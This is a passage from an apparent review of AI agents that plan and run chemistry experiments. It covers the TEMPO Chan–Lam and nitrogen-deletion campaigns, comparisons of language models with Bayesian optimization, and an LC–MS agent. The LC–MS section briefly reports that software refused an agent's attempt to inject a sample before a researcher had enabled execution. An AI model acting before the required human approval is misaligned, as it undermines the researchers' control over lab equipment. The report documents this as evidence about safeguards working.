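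| ChemCrow, repellent and catalysts | Four syntheses | Bran and colleagues report the expected compounds | Found the compounds, planned the routes, adapted the steps to the platform | Made the requests, gave permission to start |
| ChemCrow, chromophore | One compound | Mass spectrometry, NMR and light absorption | Trained the predictor, chose the molecule, suggested a synthesis | Supplied the data, made and measured the compound |
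| Gemini, semiconductors | One attempt per material | Schmidgall and colleagues report single-layer growth | Adapted recipes to the laboratory | Described the equipment, worked with the agent on the experiments |
| Co-Scientist, MXene | About 25 | Layered material, atomic structure unconfirmed | Suggested a safer ingredient, generated recipes | Ran the experiments with a semi-automated furnace |
| Self-Building Labs, quantum dots | One 96-well plate | Light emission | Wrote the protocol, ran the robots, handled the plate | Prepared solutions, filled the source plate, approved the plan |
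| Self-Building Labs, flow reactions | Ten | NMR | Developed the handling procedures, ran the reactions | Supplied the machine, supervised, helped set the needle depth |

Wang prefers to describe the furnace work as collaboration between people and AI from start to finish, rather than as a full closed loop. In Toronto, the software took over much of the plate handling that people had done for Coscientist, but people still mixed the chemicals. People also supplied facts that the instruments couldn't detect. The camera on RoboChem-Flex, for instance, couldn't establish how deep the needle should go, so an operator helped set the depth. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a step had worked.

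### Chemical skill or integration?

These experiments arguably show only that models, software and machines can be made to work together. Suzuki couplings are textbook chemistry, and the catalysts ChemCrow made were already known. When Bran and colleagues compared answers about how to make DEET, GPT-4 did better without ChemCrow's tools, probably because it had memorized the synthesis. Making DEET on a robot is therefore very weak evidence that the agent could plan a difficult synthesis.

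The usual reply is that the obstacle was integrating AI with laboratory equipment. Bai and colleagues note that automated laboratories can normally run only the procedures that people built them for. Wenbin Kang of City University of Hong Kong, who was not involved in the furnace study, told Sun that the study's most important achievement was connecting AI to experimental hardware. Known reactions are also a sensible way to test a new connection, because if a reliable reaction fails, researchers can suspect the equipment or the code before the chemistry.

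This reply is mostly right, but it changes what the experiments need to measure.

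## Searching for new reactions in high-throughput laboratories

The two campaigns that used Molecule.one's Maria in 2026, first with GPT-5.4 and then with Gemini 4, searched for new chemistry. Maria's laboratory, near Warsaw, ran the experiments for both.

### A mild oxidant for a difficult coupling

The first campaign was on the Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a nitrogen to a carbon. The reactants were a boronic acid (here an aromatic ring with a boron group) and a primary sulfonamide (which has an NH2 group attached to sulfur). Sulfonamides appear in many medicines, but the sulfur group draws electrons away from the nitrogen and makes it less reactive, so yields are usually low.

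The copper also needs an oxidant, because it gains an electron each time it joins two fragments and must lose that electron before it can react again. Oxygen from the air usually removes it. But oxidants can also attack the boronic acid and replace its boron with oxygen, a side reaction called oxidative deboronation. Adding an oxidant could therefore raise or lower the yield.

The researchers began by prompting GPT-5.4 to consider whether some general strategy could improve some class of reaction, and the model generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the small group of top-ranked proposals and chose four to test. One, OAI-M1-03, was that mild oxidants such as TEMPO, a stable compound with an unpaired electron, could improve the coupling of primary sulfonamides.

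OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* describes how GPT-5.4 arrived at its proposal. The model first considered greener solvents, then boric acid as an additive, and then settled on primary sulfonamides as a more specific target. Chemists then told it to keep the substrates (the molecules to be joined) and explore different reaction conditions. The model included TEMPO among several oxidants mainly to learn how the reaction works, and the document calls it "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". Because the document is an edited summary, it is better evidence of the order of the ideas than of what prompted each one.

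The experiments combined 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, giving 96 pairs. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* that the first round tested every pair under 53 sets of conditions, for 5,088 reactions, and compared ten oxidants. With one copper atom for every ten sulfonamide molecules, the mean yield was 12.2% without an added oxidant and 19.6% with TEMPO. Most of the other oxidants, including hydrogen peroxide, lowered the yield and destroyed more of the boronic acid.

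GPT-5.4 then reanalyzed the data and proposed a second round, which varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper, among other things. This round tested 52 sets of conditions in another 4,992 reactions, bringing the total to 10,080. The best conditions used two molecules of TEMPO for each molecule of sulfonamide, and twice as much copper as before. They gave a mean yield of 25.2%, compared with 16.6% for the control without TEMPO.

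Oxidative deboronation fell from 37.3% to 30.2% at the same copper loading, so TEMPO may work partly by protecting the boronic acid. Nobody has established the mechanism yet. A much cheaper derivative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked almost as well and is easier to wash out with water.

According to OpenAI, the largest human correction to the experimental plan was to avoid the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), because chemists worried that it would react with the stronger oxidants. Several of GPT-5.4's intermediate plans had put DMSO and peroxides in the same wells.

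### What the yields and bench repeats measure

OpenAI reported the improvement in three main ways, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean estimated yield | Rose from 16.6% to 25.2% | How much product does the method give on average? |
| Share of reactions above 30% yield | Rose from 15.6% to 37.5% | How often does it give a useful amount? |
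| Repeats at bench scale | Higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs | Does the improvement hold in ordinary laboratory work? |

The share of pairs above 30% rose from the equivalent of 15 in 96 to 36 in 96. The mean alone doesn't show this, because it would have risen by about as much if every pair had gone from 17% to 25%, with none passing 30%. The share above 30% matters more than the mean to a medicinal chemist, who usually needs enough of one particular compound to test. Rzymkowski and colleagues also used this share to choose the best conditions in the first round.

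The 30% threshold is crude, though, because a rise from 29% to 31% counts as a success but one from 35% to 90% does not. About 60 of the 96 pairs were still below 30% with TEMPO.

OpenAI also says that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (seven of eight) and 83% of the sulfonamides (ten of twelve). These results average each compound's yields over all its partners, so individual pairs could still have done worse.

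The screening yields are estimated from how much light each product absorbs, and some compounds absorb far more strongly than others. Rzymkowski and colleagues corrected for this with absorption values predicted by quantum-chemical calculations. An error in a prediction should distort that product's yields about equally with and without TEMPO. The comparison between the two conditions, including the direction of the change, is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves or the share above 30%.

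Each well also held only 28.6 microliters, while the bench reactions used about 560 times as much sulfonamide at three times the concentration. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, cautioned that measured yields tend to be lower at microliter scale than in larger runs (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*).

The 14 bench comparisons came in two sets. For the first four, the team chose pairs that had done relatively well with TEMPO in the screen. They also gave the reactions without TEMPO four times as much copper, because that amount had worked best without TEMPO. TEMPO still raised the yield in three cases, from 10% to 33%, from 27% to 59% and from 36% to 99%. In the fourth, the yield fell from 49% to 42%. Because of how the team picked these pairs, the results show that good hits from the screen can be repeated on the bench, but not how a typical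 pair would do.

The other ten comparisons were a harder test because they used equal amounts of copper, and nine of the ten boronic acids had not been in the screen. TEMPO gave more product in eight cases. The effect ranged from 18 times as much product for one pair to less than a quarter as much for another. TEMPO helped with all seven boronic acids that had electron-poor rings but only one of the other three, which gives chemists a rough idea of when it is worth trying.

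### How new the result is, and what happened to the other proposals

Chemists had used TEMPO in this reaction before. Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the reaction is named after, and his colleagues tried it in their early work, where it only occasionally did better than oxygen. Rzymkowski and colleagues found just two later studies that deliberately used it to develop a method. An older precedent for combining copper and TEMPO also appears in GPT-5.4's rewritten reasoning. The new finding is that TEMPO helps with a fairly wide range of primary sulfonamides.

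The fate of the other three proposals is less clear, and accounts differ slightly. OpenAI said in June that the laboratory had confirmed two and disproved one, and that analysis was continuing. Byrski says in XYZ's *The race to build the AI scientist* that one hypothesis failed, one is the published result, one remains undisclosed and one still needs a few more data points. Neither account describes the chemistry involved.

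So three of the four proposals may have worked, but outsiders can examine only one. It is also hard to know how much the model's ranking helped, since nobody tested a sample of the proposals it ranked lower.

### Deleting a nitrogen atom in one pot

The second campaign aimed for a new process rather than an improvement to an existing one. Chemists often join an amine to an aldehyde by reductive amination, which leaves a nitrogen atom between the two fragments. The new process, G-M1-001-RA, then removes the nitrogen so that the carbons on either side bond directly to each other. This is an example of skeletal editing, which means changing a molecule's framework by a single atom. The process is "one-pot", meaning that all the steps happen in the same vessel, so chemists don't have to isolate the product in between.

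Сизов (2026) reports in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* that the project began on 2 October, when the researchers asked Gemini 4 and Maria for ideas. They gave the kind of guidance a professor might give a graduate student, suggesting a look at promising new reagents and asking for a one-pot procedure. Three days later, the system had proposed deleting a nitrogen and produced a detailed plan for testing this.

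On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, enough to fill four 96-well plates. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the laboratory ran it two days later. Maria's analysis took another six days. The reactions had produced some promising intermediates but had not removed the nitrogen.

Chemists tested the products and traced the failures to two incompatible starting ingredients, which were present in nearly all 384 experiments. Neither the people nor the AI had noticed the incompatibility beforehand. The one experiment that worked did not contain the troublesome ingredient.

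The chemists ran a few experiments of their own and then asked Gemini and Maria for another round, telling them to replace that ingredient and adjust other conditions. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In one of the last runs, six of seven one-pot reactions gave the intended change. By 1 November the team had shown that the process worked with a wide range of starting materials. These are counts of successful reactions, so they shouldn't be compared with the Chan–Lam yields.

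The failed round shows that a screen of hundreds of wells provides little extra information if nearly all of them have the same flaw. A handful of trial reactions with the main ingredients might have exposed the problem before the team spent eight days on the full plan. But the plan was varied enough to include one well without the bad ingredient, and that well pointed to the solution.

The researchers also reported that the AI misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. They think that more computing power could fix some of the system's shortcomings, but that the agent methods also need improvement.

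*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* notes that most of the products have no exact match in Enamine REAL or Freedom Space, two very large catalogs of compounds that suppliers offer to make to order. The process could therefore give chemists access to molecules they can't easily order, although this doesn't show whether those molecules would make good drugs.

### Who did what

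The division of labor behind the label "near-autonomous" looks like this:

| Task | Chan–Lam coupling | Nitrogen deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the direction | Chemists wrote the prompts and steered the model between phases | Researchers suggested new reagents and asked for a one-pot procedure |
| Proposing the chemistry | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 4 and Maria |
| Planning the first round | Maria, with human corrections | Maria, with human corrections |
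| Running the screens | Maria's laboratory, with people helping to prepare materials | Maria's laboratory |
| Analyzing the first round | Maria and GPT-5.4 | Maria, but chemists found out why it had failed |
| Planning the second round | GPT-5.4 and Maria | Gemini 4 and Maria, after chemists had identified the ingredient to replace |

In the Chan–Lam campaign, people also did the bench repeats and wrote the paper.

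"Near-autonomous" is a reasonable description if measured by hours of work, since a chemist running three reactions a day without a day off would need more than nine years to run 10,080. But people made several of the most important decisions. They picked four proposals from a shortlist and worked out why the first nitrogen-deletion screen had failed. If people had waited, Gemini and Maria might have found the cause themselves by comparing the one successful well with the others.

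The developers don't entirely agree on the role people played in the OpenAI project. Byrski told XYZ that it had succeeded "without a critical role for humans". The record fits OpenAI's announcement much better, which says that human judgment remained essential and that the work doesn't show AI can run a chemistry research program from end to end.

### Is this ordinary screening with a new planner?

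A skeptic could give the laboratory most of the credit. High-throughput screening is an established way to improve reactions, and Abigail Doyle's group had already run 3,904 Chan–Lam reactions with primary sulfonamides. Rzymkowski and colleagues used those results to set their starting conditions. Molecule.one (2025) also reported that the laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week before either campaign began. At that rate, the whole Chan–Lam screen would have taken less than a week. A chemist comparing ten oxidants might well have included TEMPO.

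Stanisław Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, had in effect replied to this objection. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, he writes that the model had a broad goal rather than a fixed list of additives to choose from, and that it connected TEMPO's role in other oxidation reactions with its use as a probe in this one. He also argues that cheap experiments change which ideas are worth trying, and calls the result "engineered serendipity". He thinks that with fewer reactions available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery.

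This is a good reply to the claim that the model did nothing new, since an ordinary screen starts after someone has chosen the question. But it also partly supports the skeptic. If the model doubted that TEMPO would help, and TEMPO was tested only because the screen was so large, the discovery owes at least as much to the laboratory as to the model's chemical judgment. Jastrzębski himself says the model's reasoning was sometimes unclear or simplistic.

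The results show that a model can plan a productive screen, but not that it plans better than experienced chemists or a statistical optimizer. A direct comparison would settle this, but neither campaign appears to have included one. The chemists could work with the same broad goal, laboratory and number of reactions, and judges could assess both sets of results without knowing who planned them. A statistical optimizer with the same list of oxidants might find TEMPO in far fewer reactions.

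Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint on the Chan–Lam result, and OpenAI says their assessments supported its novelty. The preprint acknowledges comments from Lam, Doyle, Mikołaj Chromiński and Tim Cernak of the University of Michigan. OpenAI quotes Cernak calling the reaction "a powerful demonstration" and praising its mild conditions and range of substrates. Rzymkowski and colleagues are more reserved about the range and describe the results as strongly substrate-dependent.

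GPT-5.4 included TEMPO without predicting that it would raise the yield. One expert comment in XYZ is therefore too generous in comparing the proposal to Move 37, the surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played against a champion in 2016. AlphaGo selected that move because it predicted that the move would help it win.

As of early December 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published a replication of either result. It is too early to expect one for the nitrogen deletion, which was announced on 30 November. Chemists can repeat the Chan–Lam reactions from the published procedures, but they can't recheck the 10,080 yield estimates without the raw screening data, and Byrski told Buntz that there was no plan to release it.

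## Choosing the next experiment with language models or Bayesian optimization

Some laboratories can test thousands of reactions in a week, but most can test only a few dozen, so they need a good way to choose the next experiment from the results so far. Bayesian optimization makes this choice with statistics, while a language model can draw on chemical knowledge from its training.

### How Bayesian optimization picks an experiment

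Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, to past results. For each untried set of conditions, the surrogate gives a predicted yield, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar yields.

Suppose a chemist expects a yield of about 40% from any conditions, give or take 20 points, and the first experiment gives 60%. If the yields of an untried set of conditions and the tested one have a correlation of r, and the measurement is exact, the surrogate predicts:

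μ = 40 + r(60 − 40)

σ = 20√(1 − r²)

For very similar conditions, with r = 0.9, this gives a yield of 58% with an uncertainty of 8.7 points. For very different conditions, with r = 0.2, it gives 44% and 19.6 points. The calculation is longer with more experiments, but the surrogate's uncertainty still increases as conditions differ more from those already tested.

An acquisition rule then turns μ and σ into a score for each candidate. A common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best yield so far, f*. A result below f* counts as zero improvement. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the formula is:

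EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Φ(z) is the chance that the candidate beats f*, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Here are two candidates when the best yield so far is 60%:

| Candidate | μ | σ | z | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62 | 2 | 1 | 84% | 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 ≈ 2.2 |
| B | 55 | 15 | −0.33 | 37% | −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 ≈ 3.8 |

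The rule picks B, even though B will probably do worse than 60%. When B beats the record, it does so by about 10 points on average, compared with only 2.6 for A. A greedy rule, which ranks options only by μ, would pick A, and B might never be tested.

The surrogate also needs a way to measure similarity between reaction conditions. This is easy for temperatures but hard for solvents. The simplest encoding treats every pair of solvents as equally different, so toluene is no closer to xylene than to water. Adding chemical properties such as size and polarity can fix this, but MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* that doing so improved Bayesian optimization on one reaction dataset and made it worse on two others.

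### How a language model picks one

In MacKnight and colleagues' setup, the prompt lists the goal, the options for each variable and all the results so far. The model looks for trends, suggests which factors matter, explains its reasoning and chooses the next experiment. It doesn't have to calculate μ or σ.

A language model should have its biggest advantage over Bayesian optimization at the start, when Bayesian optimization has no data and often begins with random conditions. The language model's training data may already include which ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst) tend to suit a reaction. Later, the model has to balance this information against a handful of noisy measurements, and it has no fixed formula for doing so.

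A language model can also repeat an experiment or suggest an option that isn't on the list. MacKnight and colleagues counted both against the budget. Models that often repeated experiments tended to settle quickly on poor conditions. A harness could prevent repeats by checking each suggestion against past experiments.

### Tests on published reactions

Most comparisons use a lookup table of yields already measured for nearly every combination of conditions. When an optimizer picks a combination, software returns its yield immediately, so researchers can repeat a campaign many times without running new experiments.

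Boiko and colleagues turned two such tables into a game for Coscientist in 2023. One covered a Suzuki coupling and the other a Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, which joins an amine to an aromatic ring. GPT-4 had up to 20 turns, enough to try 5.2% of the first table and 6.9% of the second. The score for each turn was the normalized advantage:

(yield − average yield) / (maximum yield − average yield)

If the average in the table is 40% and the maximum is 90%, a yield of 65% scores 0.5. Random choices score zero on average.

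In the Suzuki game, GPT-4 made better first guesses when the prompt included ten yields from random conditions, but it reached the same best score without them. It beat standard Bayesian optimization with either prompt. The optimizer's scores for individual turns stayed near zero, but this may only mean it was exploring more, so Boiko and colleagues recommend comparing the best result so far. GPT-4 was ahead on that measure too.

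MacKnight and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 18 language models and six versions of Bayesian optimization. Each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suzuki coupling, conversion | 960 | Too easy, since random choices also reached nearly 100% |
| Suzuki coupling, yield | 3,696 | Bayesian optimization did well, and the best language models matched or beat it |
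| Buchwald–Hartwig coupling | 4,608 | Anthropic and OpenAI models did significantly better |
| Reductive amination | 768 | Anthropic and OpenAI models did significantly better |
| Amide coupling | 648 | Language models did well |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 5,684 | Mixed, and sensitive to how the researchers combined repeat measurements |

The language models' advantage grew when good conditions were scarce. If 5% of the conditions are good, 20 random experiments will find at least one 64% of the time. If only 1% are good, the chance falls to 18%, so knowing which conditions to try first helps much more.

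Optimization on the Chan–Lam dataset aimed for more of the desired product and less of a by-product, and repeat measurements sometimes disagreed. MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the language models gave too much weight to single high results. Several models improved when the prompt included the paper behind the dataset, but a chemist optimizing an unknown reaction would have no such paper.

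A newer comparison is less favorable to language models. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on seven datasets, including reactions, proteins and metal catalysts, in campaigns of 30 to 100 experiments. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no language model setup decisively beat even the average statistical method across all seven.

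On average, chemical knowledge helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, with effects ranging from slight harm to a gain of 2.6 batches. It could also mislead a model. In one dataset, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand across 750 selections.

Differences in setup probably explain much of the difference in results. Good first guesses matter more with only 20 experiments than with 50 or 100. Akke and colleagues also took most of their statistical models from papers that had tuned them on the same datasets, which made them harder to beat. A laboratory starting on a new reaction wouldn't have an optimizer already tuned for that reaction.

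### Whether the models learn from the results

A language model could do well in these tests from prior knowledge alone. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, checked for this by giving an agent false feedback. The agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds, looking for those whose disruption would cause a particular change in human cells. In one version, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene came with another gene's outcome.

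Shuffling the results made almost no difference. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a total of about 265 hits across the five datasets with the true results and 270 with the shuffled ones. Two small open models also did about as well without the true results. Gupta and colleagues ran this test only on genes, so it is indirect evidence about chemistry, and the models are now old.

More recent models do seem to use feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) returned to gene experiments and found that every language model tested did worse without the results of earlier rounds. However, in simulated campaigns on 36 protein datasets, *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) found no detectable gain from letting a language model revise its decisions after every batch of 96 measurements, compared with following one initial recommendation.

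To study how the models revised their estimates, Akke and colleagues used another language model to estimate, from the optimizer's reasoning, the probability it assigned to each option being part of the best combination. A rational optimizer shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its next revision, because it would already have made that change. The models' revisions were partly predictable, in a pattern that shows they overreacted to new results.

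The models also kept choosing conditions close to those already in the prompt. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts, but their plans to explore had little connection with how new their choices were. Telling them to consider uncertainty didn't help. Akke and colleagues think this habit may explain Gupta's result. Shuffling the results leaves the same genes in the prompt, so a model that searches near them will make similar choices either way.

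MacKnight and colleagues had reported that language models explore more than Bayesian optimization. Their disagreement with Akke and colleagues may come partly from how each group measured exploration. MacKnight's group measured how evenly a campaign used the options for each variable, while Akke's measured the distance to the nearest earlier experiment. A chemist who changes one ingredient at a time can eventually try every solvent and ligand without running an experiment that differs much from an earlier one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reasoning models in the newer study also tried fewer of the available options.

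### What the models may have seen in training

Published datasets may also be part of a language model's training data, so a good score could come from memory. Boiko and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had seen their two tables, though they argued that its first guesses would have been better if it had. Their argument makes perfect recall unlikely, but GPT-4 could still have read which ligands worked best without remembering any yields.

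MacKnight and colleagues point out that the models did well on the amide dataset, which was probably too recent to be in the training data. Amide coupling is one of the most familiar reactions in medicinal chemistry, though, so this result is good evidence of general knowledge but gives little indication of how the models would do on unfamiliar reactions.

Akke and colleagues varied the prompt to try to tell whether the models were reasoning or recalling answers. One version gave the real chemical names. Another replaced most of them with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept properties such as size and charge. A third removed the chemistry and asked the model to choose among things like cars and trees. Scores with real names and generic labels were often similar, which suggests that the models were using the properties instead of recalling the answers.

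They also removed a dataset of perovskites, a family of crystals, from the main comparison because the models showed strong signs of having memorized it. They avoided Suzuki coupling data, which both earlier studies had used, because the models appeared to know the reaction well.

Language models can remember the answers even to abstract mathematical test problems. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to find the maximum of well-known test functions in 120 evaluations. It beat Bayesian optimization on most of them and found the exact maximum of two, but it no longer found those two maxima exactly when the researchers stretched and flipped the axes. The model had sometimes recognized the function from a few points and remembered where its maximum was.

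The cleanest test would use reactions that nobody has published, with the language model and the optimizer running the same number of real experiments.

### Which problems suit which method

MacKnight and colleagues offer advice on choosing a method, and the other studies support some of it.

| Problem | Reasonable first choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar reaction, many named ingredients, few good combinations | Language model | Knowledge of the reaction improves the early choices |
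| Reaction with little published work | Bayesian optimization | It doesn't depend on earlier literature |
| Temperature, time or concentration on a continuous scale | Bayesian optimization | Similarity is easy to calculate |
| Several goals at once | Bayesian optimization | It can handle conflicting measurements explicitly |
| Ingredients that nobody has listed | Language model | An optimizer normally searches a fixed list |

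The evidence for some rows is thin because none of the six reaction datasets had a continuous variable and only one had several goals. Hu and colleagues did test continuous problems, and their results suggest that Claude Opus 5 can compete with Bayesian optimization on them but is less reliable.

The last row may matter most in a search for new chemistry, such as the one in which GPT-5.4 proposed TEMPO. *RxnOptBench* (2026) notes that Bayesian optimization usually also assumes a fixed reaction type.

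Designing molecules is an even more open problem. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 propose molecules to meet 23 targets, using 210 evaluations by scoring software per target. Its ten best molecules scored 0.596 on average, about the same as the 0.590 of GenMol, a model trained specifically on molecules. ExLLM, which combines a language model with more optimization software, reached 0.738.

### Combining the two methods

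A hybrid method can use a language model for chemical knowledge and an optimizer for the calculations. BO-ICL, an early example from 2023, connected a language model to an optimization algorithm for work on catalysts.

The language model can supply only the starting points. Gupta and colleagues built a system in which the model names about five promising candidates and software fills the rest of the batch with similar ones. In a search for molecules with high ionization energies, the system found about 173 hits with Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 83 with random starting points. The model's knowledge helped, but a conventional statistical method found 283.

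A language model can also supply the measure of similarity that Bayesian optimization needs. *GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) turns a written description of each reaction into an embedding and gives it to a Gaussian process. The language model and the Gaussian process are trained together, so conditions that give similar yields come to have similar embeddings. On Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, the system found 43% of the top 5% of reactions within 50 rounds, compared with 24% when it used embeddings from an unchanged language model. *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026) uses a similar method to balance goals such as yield and cost.

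The agent can also run the laboratory and leave the choice of settings to the optimizer. In *Embodied Science Agents*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for an electrochemical treatment that removes dye from wastewater. The agent searched the literature, planned the procedure and operated the equipment, while Bayesian optimization chose from more than 200 million possible conditions. Over 15 rounds, the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%. The amount of dye is calculated from the logarithm of this share, so the treatment left 98.5% less dye at the end of the campaign than at the start.

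Giving a language model an optimizer as an optional tool is less effective. In the tests by Akke and colleagues, the tool made the models more willing to try uncertain conditions, closing about half the gap with the statistical methods, but it didn't reliably improve their scores. Removing the table of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool, made them explore even more. Their scores again didn't clearly improve, perhaps because searching close to a good result works well on some datasets.

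### Testing conditions that should fail

SynAgent, the system that grew battery films in Tokyo, uses a language model without an optimizer and has the model test its own ideas. Takahara and colleagues had GPT-5.5 keep a written account of how temperature affects the films and predict the result before each experiment. The model alternated between temperatures where it predicted success and those where it predicted failure.

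The only variable was the temperature of the surface on which the film grew, from 200 to 750 °C in steps of 10. The score was the ratio of two X-ray signals, which is higher for a better-ordered crystal. GPT-5.5 started at 600 °C, which it predicted would be nearly ideal, and the ratio was 0.001. Its next prediction was that the best temperature must be lower. It tested this at 700 °C, where it predicted failure, and the ratio was 35.6.

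The same thing happened in the tenth experiment, when GPT-5.5 predicted a ratio of 0.2 at 650 °C and the film reached 54.9. It then searched nearby and found the best result, 61.6, at 670 °C. It rated 15 of its 18 predictions correct, but the three wrong ones led to the major revisions, and two of those came from experiments it had predicted would fail.

This is a sensible remedy for a model that tends to stay close to what it has already tried. An acquisition rule that gives weight to uncertainty might also have selected a temperature in the gap between 600 and 700 °C. An earlier campaign on the same equipment used Bayesian optimization for the same task and also found the best temperature, but Takahara and colleagues didn't compare the two methods with equal budgets.

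With one variable and 56 possible temperatures, a simple grid search would also have worked. Testing every 50 degrees takes 12 experiments and shows good results at 650 and 700 °C, which leaves six experiments to search around that range. SynAgent's written account is therefore more interesting than its speed, because it describes where growth fails as well as where it works. The exact optimum is less certain, because SynAgent tested each temperature only once and the films grown between 650 and 690 °C had ratios from 54.9 to 61.6, a spread that could be ordinary variation between runs.

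## Interpreting measurements and recovering from faults

In most of these comparisons, the optimizer got each yield straight from a table. In a working laboratory, the agent has to extract the yield from raw instrument data, then decide whether the number reflects the reaction or a fault in sampling, measurement or data processing.

Chemists often check a reaction with liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC–MS). Each substance appears as a peak on a plot of signal against time, called a chromatogram. A larger peak area means more of the substance. The agent has to find the peak with the right timing and mass, measure its area and compare that area with a reference.

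The reference is often an internal standard, a substance that chemists add to every sample in the same amount after the reaction. These invented readings show how it helps:

| Well | Product signal | Internal-standard signal | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | The reaction made product |
| 2 | 250 | 500 | Same yield as well 1, but half as much sample reached the detector |
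| 3 | 0 | 1,000 | The sample arrived, but the reaction made no detectable product |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | The measurement failed, so the yield is unknown |

The reaction in well 3 failed for chemical reasons, and the agent should try different conditions. Well 4 probably has a mechanical problem, such as a blocked tip or an air bubble like the one that spoiled Coscientist's caffeine analysis. Someone has to fix the equipment or transfer the sample again. If the agent instead records a yield of zero for well 4, it may abandon a good reaction.

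Software failures are the easiest to repair. If a script measures the wrong peak or assigns a file to the wrong well, the agent can correct the script and reanalyze the data without repeating the experiment. But the script may not report an error. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures among the persistent problems of biological experiments, along with gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups.

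Identifying an unknown compound is harder than measuring an expected one, and the agent may need a second kind of measurement. *From MS/MS evidence to adaptive spectroscopic characterization* (2026) describes a model that starts from a mass spectrum and a ranked list of candidate structures, then either requests an infrared or NMR spectrum or stops, depending on how the remaining candidates differ.

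### An agent in charge of an LC–MS instrument

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that selected and interpreted measurements on a real LC–MS instrument in Toronto. The test reaction joined two molecules of p-toluidine into an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes. The agent proposed testing six oxidants at four doses each. Chemists reviewed the plan and prepared the plate's 28 wells by hand, including four controls.

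The agent can read the project's records, search the literature, analyze data and check the instrument's status without asking. Before the agent can run a campaign, a researcher has to switch on agent execution and approve the objective, the method, the wells it may use and the maximum number of injections (one injection is one run of one sample). After that, the agent can choose wells, repeat failed measurements and end the campaign by itself. It can't approve its own limits, delete records or send commands directly to the instrument.

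During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. Over the whole campaign it made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution. Most of the others were duplicates, such as a request to submit a well that was already in the queue. Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted its next step.

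The researcher got around the limits more easily than the agent did. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered in the campaign record without going through the approval step. Nobody used the emergency stop, so it remains untested in a physical campaign.

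The agent identified the product mainly by its mass. About 1% of carbon atoms are a heavier isotope, so the product, which has 14 carbons, should produce a second peak about 15% as tall as the main one. In the wells with the least product, the agent found that the ratio of the two peaks didn't match 14 carbons, which revealed an impurity overlapping the product's signal. It therefore reported the amounts in those wells as upper bounds. Three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the product consistent with the data, and an authentic sample later confirmed it.

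Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The best wells for the next three oxidants reached 6.8% to 8.2% of permanganate's top result in the agent's analysis, and 7.4% to 8.2% when the team measured the same peaks with the manufacturer's software. The uncertainty on each value is about 13%, which is too large to rank those three reliably with either analysis. The other two oxidants reached about 1% or less. An agent that looked only at how much starting material disappeared would have chosen badly, because the bleach-based mixtures used up nearly all of it but made little product.

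This agreement shows that the agent measured the peaks correctly, but both analyses used the same chromatograms, and each condition had only one well. The permanganate results are a good example of what this leaves open:

| Permanganate molecules per p-toluidine molecule | Product, agent's analysis | Product, manufacturer's software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 30% | 34% |
| 1 | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 27% | 27% |
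| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The drop at a dose of 2 is strange. Both programs found it, so the agent probably didn't misread the peak. The reaction may behave this way, or someone may have pipetted the wrong amount of oxidant into that well. The internal standard can't show which explanation is right because the chemists added it after the reaction, so they would need to repeat the reaction to find out.

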